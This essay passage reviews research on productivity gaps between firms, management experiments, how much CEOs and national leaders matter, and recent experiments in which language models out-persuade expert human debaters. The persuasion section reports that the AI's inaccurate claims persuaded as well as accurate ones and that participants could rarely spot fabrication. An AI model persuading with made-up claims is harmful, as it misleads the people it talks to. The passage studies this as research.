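Surveys rarely record how many goods a plant makes, so researchers usually estimate its output from sales. The only bakery in a village can charge more for the same loaf, which makes it look more productive than a bakery with competitors. Efficient plants often charge less, which can make them look less productive than they are. Syverson therefore thinks figures based on sales tend to understate differences in physical efficiency.

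Market power makes efficiency harder to measure, but it may be what a good strategist was trying to win. The baker's high price is a result of skill if the baker became the only one in the village by outmanoeuvring two rivals, but not if the baker inherited the only shop. Sales figures don't show which happened.

*Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2008) distinguishes physical productivity from revenue productivity, which also depends on a plant's prices. In the model, an efficient plant expands and cuts its prices until it earns no more from each extra unit of input than other plants do. Without obstacles to expansion, the most and least efficient plants would therefore have the same revenue productivity. Gaps in revenue productivity are a sign of such obstacles, for example a state bank that lends cheaply to politically connected firms and refuses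 others.

| Comparison of plants within an industry | United States, 1997 | China, 2005 | India, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue productivity, 90th to 10th percentile | 3.3 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Revenue productivity, 75th to 25th percentile | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Physical productivity, 75th to 25th percentile | 3.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

The ratios in the table are comparable with one another but not with the Bureau's figures, because Hsieh and Klenow count value added, which is sales minus the cost of materials. Suppose two plants each buy £80 of materials and use the same labour and machines, but one sells its goods for £100 and the other for £110. The second has 10% more sales but 50% more value added.

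Hsieh and Klenow inferred physical output from sales and an assumption about how customers respond to prices, so their measure includes the quality and variety of a plant's products. They contrast their American results with an earlier study of about a dozen industries with very uniform products. In that study, a plant one standard deviation above the average was about 25% more productive than the average. In Hsieh and Klenow's results, which cover all industries, such a plant was more than twice as productive. Gaps are evidently much smaller when plants make the same thing, though designing a better product is also a skill.

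Some gaps arise because plants can't adjust at once. If a brewery's beer suddenly becomes fashionable, the brewery will earn more from each vat until it can install new ones, even if its managers are no better than anyone else's. Other gaps are between plants of the same firm. Klenow (2022) lists among the main facts about American manufacturing that these gaps account for much of the variation in value added per unit of capital. Strategy set at headquarters can't easily explain such differences between a firm's own plants.

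Many apparent gaps are errors in the records. Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2020), in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, detect some of these errors by comparing changes in manufacturing plants' recorded sales and inputs. Suppose a plant spends £100 on inputs and earns £100, but its records add £50 of sales that don't exist. It appears to earn £1.50 for every £1 it spends. If the plant expands by 10% and the £50 error stays the same, its recorded spending rises by 10% but its recorded sales rise only from £150 to £160, or 6.7%. If recorded sales respond weakly to inputs mainly in the plants that look most productive, errors are probably inflating those plants' figures.

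Bils and colleagues used this to correct estimates of how much more a country could produce by moving workers and machines to the plants where they would earn most. The correction cut the apparent gains by 60% in the United States and 20% in India. It may be too small, because the method can't detect errors that grow in proportion to a plant's size. They also found that errors in American plant records seemed to be getting worse, so part of the increase in measured dispersion since the 1980s may come from those errors.

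Even the comparison between countries is disputed. Hsieh and Klenow estimated that allocating labour and capital across plants as efficiently as the United States does would raise manufacturing TFP by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India. Rotemberg and White (2017) found that such estimates depend heavily on how statisticians clean the data, and that India looks little worse than the United States when both countries' data are cleaned the same way.

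No single firm could collect most of the gains from moving workers and machines between plants, however large they are. A company that knew exactly which thousand plants should grow and which should shrink would still have to buy them or persuade banks and governments to act. Yudkowsky makes this distinction between a system that works badly and one that somebody can exploit.

### Known practices that went unused

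Statistics can't show whether a weak plant would improve by copying a strong one. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) tested this with an experiment in large Indian textile firms. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, the researchers approached 66 firms and 17 joined, with 28 plants between them. Consultants spent about five months with each of 14 randomly chosen plants, first diagnosing its problems and then helping to fix them. The comparison plants received only the diagnosis.

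IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India* reports that the plants had been using 19% of their labour to check for defects and repair them. The consultants taught ordinary factory routines, such as recording every defect, tracking stock, holding a daily meeting and deciding who was responsible for what.

The treated plants cut defects by about a third and stock by about a sixth, and raised output by 9.4%. Their productivity rose by about 17% in the first year. The Innovation Growth Lab puts the gain in annual profit at about $325,000. The consultants would normally have charged about $250,000, so a firm paying full price would have recovered the fee in about nine months.

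J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* gives a tentative explanation of why the owners had not done this already. They knew about simple practices such as counting defects, but didn't believe these would raise profits. They often hadn't heard of less common ones, such as standard operating procedures. Bloom and colleagues also found that competition had not driven badly managed firms out of business.

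When the researchers returned nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) report that the most common explanations were that managers had left and that directors lacked time. The treated plants were still far ahead of the comparison group, with a gap of 19.7 percentage points in the share of listed practices they used, according to a World Bank blog post by one of the researchers. The Innovation Growth Lab reports that they also ran 26.7% more looms per employee than plants that had received only the diagnosis.

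The new practices spread to other plants owned by the same firms, but hardly at all to other firms in the study. A rival that copied them early could therefore have kept its advantage for years. The experiment is stronger evidence of an exploitable weakness than a list of blunders would be, because random assignment shows that the practices caused the improvement.

The experiment was small, though, and the 17 firms volunteered, so they may have had more to gain than the 49 that stayed out. The improvement also closed only part of the gap with the best plants. A plant at the 10th percentile would need about ten successive gains of 17% to reach the 90th, based on Hsieh and Klenow's figures for India.

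The consultants taught the mills what good factories elsewhere already did, so the mills gained by moving up a part of the skill chain that others had climbed long before. This is consistent with both a shallow game, in which a checklist captures most of the available gain, and a deep one, in which much more remains to be gained after the checklist.

The World Management Survey has looked for similar differences across thousands of firms in many countries. Interviewers who don't know a firm's financial results telephone its plant managers and score their answers from 1 to 5 on practices such as monitoring production, setting targets and promoting good workers. Firms with higher scores tend to be more productive and more profitable. The survey alone can't show that good management causes these results, because profitable firms can also afford better managers, but the Indian experiment makes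 a causal effect more believable.

The scale stops at 5, which describes the best practice known when the researchers designed the survey. A firm that invented a far better way to run a factory could still score only 5, and might score less if its method looked strange to the interviewer. The survey can therefore measure how far firms fall short of that practice, but not how far anyone could surpass it.

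### Gaps between workers

Output also varies between workers in the same job, and it seems to vary most in complex jobs. *Individual Differences in Output Variability as a Function of Job Complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) combined earlier measurements of this variation. After adjusting for measurement error and for employers' tendency to hire the better applicants, it found that the standard deviation of output was about 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones, 48% in highly complex ones, and higher still in sales.

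If output follows a bell curve, these figures imply 90–10 ratios of about 1.6, 2.4 and 4.2. Business strategy is closer to the complex jobs than to the simple ones, so this pattern somewhat supports the deep view. But a typist's output is much easier to count than a manager's, and nobody may perform well in a very complex job.

In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) argued that a bell curve understates the importance of the best performers. They examined 198 samples with more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and concluded that performance usually follows a power law. Under a power law, each doubling of the standard reduces the number of people who reach it by the same factor. If one songwriter in 100 has at least ten hits and the factor is four, one in 400 will have at least twenty and one in 1,600 at least forty. A few stars then account for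 a large share of the group's total output.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) objected in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that much of this pattern comes from the choice of measure. Most people have no awards, hit records or articles in leading journals, and the opportunities to achieve them are very unequal. A politician with a safe seat will win more elections than an equally able one in a closely divided district.

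Luck alone can make rare successes look like the work of a few stars. Suppose 1,000 equally talented actors each have a 2% chance of an award nomination every year. After 20 years, about 668 of them will have no nominations and about seven will have three or more. If an early nomination brings better parts, those seven will pull further ahead, as the popular songs did in Salganik and colleagues' experiment.

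So counts of awards and hits probably exaggerate how much people differ in ability. They may still be the right measure for someone who cares about results, since a company that hires a star gets the star's reputation as well as the talent. But if the reputation came partly from luck, a far more talented newcomer could not count on the same success.

### Room below the best and room above it

All these gaps are between people or firms that already exist. A large gap between the median plant and the best one shows that the median plant could improve, but not that the best one could.

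The size of the productivity gap between firms does not show how deep the game is, because depth depends on how much room even the best firms have to improve. An industry could have a wide gap and almost no room left at the top, as when the median plant makes 100 units a day, the best makes 200, and the laws of physics allow 205. Another industry could have no gap because every plant makes 100 units a day, even though a method that nobody has thought of would make 1,000.

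A wide gap is still useful to a newcomer who can match the best. In the first industry, a planner able to bring any ordinary plant up to 200 units could buy median plants and double their output. With enough money, it might come to own the industry while managing no better than the best humans. This large gain would come from diligence and scale, much like that of the betting programs that check thousands of prices, and would be little evidence about play beyond the human level.

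The Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that productivity varies considerably even among the most productive plants in an industry. This is weak evidence that most of them haven't reached a shared limit. If they had, we might expect many of them to be about equally productive, just as good players of noughts and crosses all play perfectly. But errors in the records would spread out the top figures even if the plants were equally good, and each plant may face a different limit.

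Growth at the frontier is better evidence, because if the best plants clearly outproduce the best plants of the decade before, the earlier ones can't have been near the limit. The Bureau's examples allow a crude check. Between 1987 and 2021, average TFP rose by 23% in American drinks manufacturing and by less than 2% in the making of vehicle bodies and trailers. If we combine those averages with the spread in each year, and assume that the spread is symmetrical in logarithms, productivity at the 75th percentile rose by about 15% in drinks and fell by about 4% in vehicle bodies and trailers.

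The estimate for drinks is fragile. Starting in 1988 would turn the 15% gain into a loss of 2 or 3%, because the measured spread jumped that year. The sample of plants also changes over time, and the 75th percentile is some way below the frontier. But the exercise shows what kind of figure we need. The trailer makers show that an industry can go a generation with almost no overall gain in productivity, though we can't tell whether they had run out of possible improvements or failed to find them.

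The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would double in about 32 years. However, average output per hour can rise because weak firms catch up or because workers get more machines, even if the best firms do not improve.

Much of the progress has also come from a few industries. In *Lessons from a Career in Productivity Research*, Baily (2023) finds that high-tech manufacturing made a large contribution to TFP growth in both the United States and Japan. Chip factories make far more powerful chips today than in 1990, mainly because engineers have learned to make smaller circuits, which doesn't require managers to be any better at outwitting their rivals.

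To separate the effect of better management from that of better technology, we would have to send a present-day management team back to a factory in 1990, with only the machines and scientific knowledge of the time. If the team ran the factory much better than its 1990 managers did, those managers were well below the limit of good management. If it did about as well, nearly all the later productivity growth came from technology. Nobody can run this experiment, but a company comes close when it buys an old plant and reorganises it without new equipment.

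Inventing a better machine is one of the best moves a competitor can make, as people who think strategic competition is a deep game could point out, and a system far better than people at engineering could earn a fortune from it. But growth from better chips isn't evidence against Barak and Edelman, whose doubts are about long-range strategy.

### When one stage holds up the rest

A competitor can become far better at one part of a job and still achieve little more overall. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied this among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, and compared what happened next. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: automatic code completion, agents that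 work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of the work | Amount with AI tools, relative to the amount without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Sets of changes saved ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Finished releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work that remains, because somebody still has to review the changes and decide when the product is ready. They estimate that code and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simple version of their model, with equal weight on each, output is

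(½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code, H is the amount of human work on it, and both start at 1. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%.

The comparison between developers was not a randomised experiment, and people may adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching developers on their earlier activity, and found no sign that the two groups were already diverging. Experiments also provide some support for the first stage. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials in which companies gave a random selection of their programmers an AI assistant that completed code. Among 4,867 developers, those with the assistant finished about 26% more tasks, although the plausible range is wide,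 from roughly 6% to 46%.

Researchers disagree about who benefits most from AI. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among less active developers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers in which beginners used AI most but only experienced programmers became more productive. The studies cover different tools and measure different things, so both could be right. If the Utrecht pattern is more general, AI would widen gaps between workers, as it did between the Kenyan business owners.

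More software doesn't necessarily mean more customers. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months. Many of the additional apps had almost no users. They may have been bad, or people may have needed longer to find them.

These figures are evidence that a brilliant programmer, human or machine, wouldn't multiply a company's output simply by writing code faster. This limit isn't permanent, because an AI system that could also review code and plan releases would remove the human work that now slows output. The next obstacle might be customers with no time to try another app. Even if total use stayed the same, though, a company that releases 30% more software could win customers from a slower rival.

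## How much chief executives and political leaders matter

If strategic skill matters anywhere in business and politics, it should matter at the top, where one person's decisions affect thousands or millions of others. Leaders can also change constraints that other people have to work within. A programmer who writes code faster may still have to wait for colleagues to review it, but a chief executive can hire more reviewers or cancel the product. However, a leader's record also depends on luck, which can last for years. An oil company's profits may stay high for a decade because the oil price does, and whoever runs the company then will look talented.

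### Managers who change firms

Researchers can separate a manager's effect from a firm's by following the manager to another firm. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed slightly over 500 top managers at about 600 large American firms between 1969 and 1999. Each manager had spent at least three years at each of two or more firms. They first predicted a firm's return on assets from its own average, its size and the year, then checked how much the prediction improved once they knew which of these managers worked there.

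Knowing who managed each firm increased the share of variation in annual returns that could be explained from 72% to 77%. The average return was 16%. A manager at the 75th percentile seemed to add about three percentage points to a firm's annual return, and one at the 25th percentile to subtract about three. Some of that gap must be luck, because managers stayed at each firm for only about five years on average.

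The managers' records at their second firms are a better guide to their skill. When a manager's first firm beat its expected return by one point, the second firm beat its own by 0.31 of a point on average. Habits carried over better than success, with equivalent figures of 0.49 for the number of acquisitions and 0.80 for dividends as a share of earnings. Barak and Edelman also doubt that talent for leadership transfers easily, and mention Steve Jobs, who did far better at Apple than at his other computer company, NeXT.

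Boards might hire acquisitive managers when they already plan to buy other companies. Bertrand and Schoar tested this by looking at the three years before each manager arrived, and found almost no link between the new firm's behaviour in those years and the manager's record at the first firm. The test can't rule out that a board had already chosen the changes but waited for the new manager before starting them. Managers can also raise returns by taking more risk. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo found in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* that managers whose firms' shares earned more also tended to expose those firms to more market-wide risk.

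### How much of the effect is chance

Other researchers include chief executives who never change firms. They calculate how much of the variation in return on assets depends on the year, the industry and the firm, and then how much more they can explain by knowing who the chief executive was. Most estimates of this "CEO effect" are near 15% of the variation.

Fitza (2014) argued in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* that much of the measured CEO effect is chance. Quigley and Graffin (2017) describe his test in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*. He found an effect of 17.7% in real data, and still found an average effect of 13.3% after replacing every firm's returns with random numbers. He concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0% was clearly distinguishable from chance.

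Random numbers produce an effect because the calculation gives each executive a separate average, which always fits some of the noise. Quigley and Graffin's sample has 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 firms and 3,627 executives, so calculating an average for each executive adds 2,228 averages to those for the firms. Pure noise should produce an effect of 2,228/20,348, or 11%. When they ran the calculation on random numbers, they got 11.0%.

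But subtracting all of this from the real effect overcorrects, because the random numbers are entirely noise, while noise makes up only a little over half of the variation in real returns. Chance should therefore account for about six points of the 18.0% that Quigley and Graffin found in real data, leaving about 12%. Their standard correction gives 13.0%. Another method, designed for executives grouped within firms and firms within industries, gives 21.8%. Both methods find practically no effect in random numbers.

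So far Quigley and Graffin have the better argument, but their methods assume that luck in one year is unrelated to luck in the next, so the oil company's long boom would still count as the chief executive's work. Fitza (2017) replies in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that most of the apparent effect of chief executives is chance under more realistic assumptions about luck.

### Reshuffling the leaders

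Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, designed a test that allows for runs of good or bad luck. They keep each country's or company's results in their real order but shuffle its leaders, without changing the length of anyone's term. If three leaders served for eight, two and five years, a shuffle might put the five-year leader first and the eight-year leader last. Booms and slumps stay in place, so only the match between leaders and results changes. If leaders matter, the real terms should fit the results better than most shuffled ones.

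American mayors seem to explain 61% of the variation in employment growth between cities and years, but the figure is the same when the mayors are shuffled. After Berry and Fowler removed each city's average and applied the same standard correction as Quigley and Graffin, shuffled mayors still seemed to explain 21%. The correction therefore doesn't reliably remove luck that persists from year to year, though the error is probably smaller for chief executives, because return on assets has shorter swings than city employment.

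| Leaders | Clear effect on | No clear effect on |
|---|---|---|
| National leaders | Economic growth | Growth in countries that were always democracies |
| American governors | State revenue, federal aid, property crime | Income, employment |
| American mayors | Nothing tested | Income, employment, city payrolls, crime |
| Chief executives | Cash holdings | Eight other measures, including return on assets |
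| Coaches in six American sports leagues | Winning | Points scored, in professional baseball and football |

The test found almost no evidence that chief executives matter. Even if they made no difference, there would be about a 37% chance that at least one of nine independent measures would pass the test by luck. The sample covered nearly 600 firms from 1970 onwards, and the test was better able to detect an effect for chief executives than for national leaders. However, if Berry and Fowler measured profits as they measured national income, by growth on the previous year, an executive who raised profits once and kept them high would show little effect.

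The evidence of an effect was stronger for national leaders. Only three of 1,000 shuffles of their terms fitted the growth figures more closely than the real terms did. Berry and Fowler estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. Over ten years, that would make an economy about 16% larger than it would be under an average leader.

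The estimate that political leaders account for 24% of the variation in countries' growth makes them seem more important than they are. A country's growth typically varies by 6.0 points from year to year, so the 24% seems to compare one standard deviation with another. The studies of chief executives compare variances, and by that measure political leaders account for only about 6%.

Jones and Olken reached nearly the same 1.5 points in 2005 using a different method. Voters and rivals often remove a leader because the economy is doing badly, but a fatal illness or accident is unlikely to depend on growth. Berry and Fowler report that Jones and Olken found 57 such deaths in office among 130 countries since 1945. Jones and Olken compared growth in the last two years before each death with growth in the successor's first two years, and found larger changes than chance would produce.

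A leader's sudden death can disrupt a country no matter who takes over. Another group of researchers found that growth was on average 0.2 percentage points lower in the five years after such a death. Jones and Olken tried leaving out the first year or two after a death to allow for the disruption. The two methods are very different, so their agreement is good evidence that national leaders affect growth.

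It is less clear where leaders matter most. Jones and Olken found that leaders had an effect in autocracies but not in democracies, and Berry and Fowler later found much the same. But Easterly and Pennings, in *Leader Value Added*, found that leaders of autocracies were no more likely to stand out than leaders of democracies. Autocrats have more freedom to act on both good and terrible ideas. If their results differ mostly because some of them ruin their countries, the differences are weak evidence of how much a brilliant ruler could achieve.

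We also usually can't tell which leaders were good. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 6.0 points and each year is independent, a 1.5-point advantage would take 64 years to reach twice its standard error. Easterly and Pennings conclude that a country's average growth under a leader is almost useless as a measure of what that leader contributed.

### The test scores of people at the top

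Barak and Edelman look at who becomes a leader rather than what leaders achieve. Their figures come from Dal Bó and colleagues, who recorded how Swedish men in various occupations had scored on the army's entrance tests.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
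| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Chief executives of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on intelligence tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information well were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean. The average score for these chief executives would put a man at about the 80th percentile. Barak and Edelman accept that there is more to intelligence than test scores, but they expect AI's main advantage over people to be in processing large amounts of information quickly, an ability they think the scores roughly measure.

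Grace makes a similar argument from income. She reports that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives also score only slightly above average. But income is an even less direct measure of strategic skill than a job title, because many clever people choose research or teaching over better-paid work.

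### Why leaders aren't the cleverest people

The Swedish scores could not have averaged three standard deviations above the mean, because the army marks its tests on a nine-point scale with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2. Even the top mark is only about two standard deviations above the mean. The gap between 0.85 and three is therefore weak evidence that ability matters little, though the scale doesn't explain why executives score below doctors.

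Selection can also be strong even when the average score is modest, because few people have extreme scores. If each extra standard deviation multiplies a man's chance of running a large company by the same factor, an average of 0.85 implies a factor of about 2.3. A man three standard deviations above the mean would then be about 13 times as likely to run a large company as a man of average ability, yet fewer than 2% of chief executives would score that high. By the same calculation, he would be about 37 times as likely to be a doctor as a man of average ability.

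Leaders also need qualities that the tests don't measure, such as energy, patience and the ability to win people's trust. Suppose companies chose their chief executives from the top 0.1% in overall leadership ability, and this ability had a correlation of 0.25 with test scores. The executives' average score would then be about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, almost exactly the average in the Swedish data. The correlation would be 0.25 if leadership ability consisted of 16 equally important and unrelated qualities and the tests measured one of them.

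This supports part of Barak and Edelman's case, because leaders seem to be chosen for qualities that have little to do with test scores. But those qualities may not be the ones that make a company or country succeed. Medical schools select students largely by their grades, which depend partly on the same abilities as the army's tests. Boards and voters have no comparable exam, and may choose someone for being confident, well connected or tall.

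Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies would do better with cleverer chief executives, because companies pay so much for the ones they have. High pay gives boards a reason to choose well, but not a way to identify who is good. Identifying good leaders can be hard even in sport, where everyone agrees on the score. Over 17 seasons, Bill Belichick's teams at the New England Patriots, an American football club, were 18 percentage points more likely to win than an average coach's would have been. Berry and Fowler simulated 10,000 leagues in which all coaches were equally good, and only five produced a record like his. Yet they couldn't confidently call any coach in the league's history better than average based on only the first four seasons of a career. A board that has to judge a chief executive after four annual reports has less evidence than four seasons of games provide.

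The scores rise with company size, from 0.4 to 0.85. This might mean that ability is worth more when there is more to manage, or that large companies receive more applications and can be choosier. Either way, this increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that ability is worthless to a leader.

### A leader outside the human range

All these studies compare human leaders with one another. When one finds no effect, how much a far better leader could achieve depends on the reason. Companies may hire chief executives who are all about equally good, in which case someone much better could still achieve a great deal. But American mayors may lack the power to change their cities' economies, in which case a brilliant mayor would do no better than an ordinary one without first getting more power from the state or the voters.

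These comparisons would not reveal a mistake that every leader makes, such as if all chief executives thought about their rivals in the same slightly wrong way. Berry and Fowler found that professional football coaches hardly differ in how often their teams pass the ball rather than run with it. They suggest that the coaches may all follow the same rules of thumb, or may all be close to the best mix. The coaches' records can't show which is true, because someone would have to try a very different mix and see whether it won more games.

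A clear effect among humans is also hard to extrapolate. If growth kept rising linearly with a leader's ability, a ruler five standard deviations above the average national leader would add 7.5 percentage points to annual growth. After ten years, the economy would be about twice as large as it would otherwise have been. But the data don't show that the relationship stays linear that far, and roads and factories take time to build even when the ruler has chosen them perfectly.

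Leadership has no rating scale like the one Grace cites for chess. An army test score shows only how a conscript ranks against other conscripts, not whether the cleverest is slightly better at planning than the average one or a hundred times better.

Skill at arithmetic brought people modest rewards, but arithmetic became very valuable once machines could do it. NASA employed people to do calculations until the 1960s, and those people did not run the agency. Barak and Edelman point out that a $10 calculator can now do sums that no human could, and that nobody fears calculators will take over the world. Engineers still gained enormously from faster calculation.

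A machine running a company might also differ from human executives in ways that they don't differ from one another. It could read every contract the company had signed and talk to every customer on the same day. No chief executive has been able to do this, so the records of chief executives contain no evidence of how valuable it would be.

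## How far persuasion can move people

Much of business and politics consists of winning over customers, voters and allies, all of whom can say no. If even the best possible argument moves few of them, a brilliant strategist will have to pay people, outlast them or manage without them, much as an ordinary one does. Similarly, a machine that could talk to every customer on the same day would gain little if conversation hardly changed what customers did.

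### What campaigns achieve

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on whether campaign contact changes which candidate Americans choose. The average effect was zero. Kalla and Broockman then added nine experiments of their own, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average was again zero.

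Contacting voters did seem to work in two rare situations. In the first, a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side invested unusually heavily in finding persuadable voters. In the second, campaigns spoke to voters long before election day and measured the effect immediately, but this effect faded.

Finding persuadable voters evidently takes some skill. Working America, an organisation that canvasses voters, ran early experiments to learn who responded to its visits. Kalla and Broockman report in a summary of the research that, in one state, using the results to choose voters produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls, experience and intuition. At that rate, a campaign needs about 180,000 conversations to gain 10,000 extra votes.

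As with chief executives, the records of human canvassers don't show what a far better persuader could achieve. Until recently, nobody could test this because no better persuader was available.

### Chatbots against champions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, and his colleagues had 19 language models discuss hundreds of political issues with people in Britain. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports that more than 42,000 people took part and that their views moved by an average of about ten points on a scale from 0 to 100. Conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a single written message. Models that included more facts were more persuasive, while tailoring the argument to the person's views and background added little. After a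 month, 36 to 42% of the effect remained.

That experiment didn't compare the models with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did, with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

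| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

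The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, 43 of them could then practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Small differences between expert persuaders, like those between fund managers, did not show that the experts had reached a ceiling. Within each group of humans, the standard deviation of persuaders' true effects seems to have been only about 0.7 points, and the researchers detected no variation among the uncoached debaters. Yet the AI averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments, four points more than the highest estimate for any individual human.

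In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven language models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

Most of the effect was temporary. Five to ten months later, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 replied. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger.

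### More words or better ones

The AI's lead came largely from its speed. Elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to nothing.

On this evidence, the AI was no better than a champion at choosing what to say in 50 words. That somewhat favours the view that people are close to the limit of persuasive skill. But a real competitor has no reason to write slowly, and speed gave the AI a large advantage in a task where Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to have none.

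Making more claims probably can't make the AI much more persuasive, though. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down, and was about 4.2 points more persuasive. Across the groups, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about 2.6 points. Another 4.2 points would therefore take about 114 claims. In a typical conversation of six replies, the AI already wrote nearly 1,800 words, which take over seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Three times as many would take more than 20 minutes. A better persuader would have to find stronger claims, and this experiment doesn't show how much stronger they could be.

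Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

### Does a donation count?

People can change their opinion about a policy without giving up any money, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each and invited them to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some talked to an AI, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

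The AI raised three times as much as professional fundraisers did, but a donation is a weak test of whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interest. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, people often give to charity voluntarily. A better test is whether people would regret the act once they fully understood it, as victims of fraud do. Handing a month's wages to a swindler would meet that standard, but giving away 21 pence and being glad to have helped a child does not.

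Persuasion also seems to weaken when the act takes more effort. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models promoted eight real petitions to 14,779 British adults. Talking to the AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another, even though signing meant giving their name and email address. But when people could raise money for the cause by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, the conversation added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer clear when one of the petitions was left out of the analysis.

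Most of the AI's effect on action was among people who already supported the cause. Eight strategies, including appeals to emotion and asking people to plan when they would act, raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 points. The strategy that changed opinions most was the worst at getting signatures. If such different strategies work about equally well, a cleverer planner may gain little by choosing between them.

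A Google DeepMind study came closer to testing self-interest, because it asked people to risk money. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*, the researchers tested 10,101 people in Britain, India and the United States, some of whom could invest in a fictional fund. The AI had more influence over financial decisions than over health or public policy. The comparison group read information cards, so the result doesn't show whether the AI would have been more persuasive than a trained salesperson.

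Narayanan and Kapoor's specific prediction remains untested, since none of these experiments compared AI with trained people at getting someone to do something they would regret. But their reasoning, that people are already near the limit of persuasion, now looks wrong for written conversation with strangers. They could reply that a fair contest would let the humans use simple tools. Hackenburg and colleagues stopped everyone from pasting text, and acknowledge that this may have slowed the human persuaders. A canvasser with a file of prepared facts might have closed much of the gap.

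### From a paid conversation to a contested campaign

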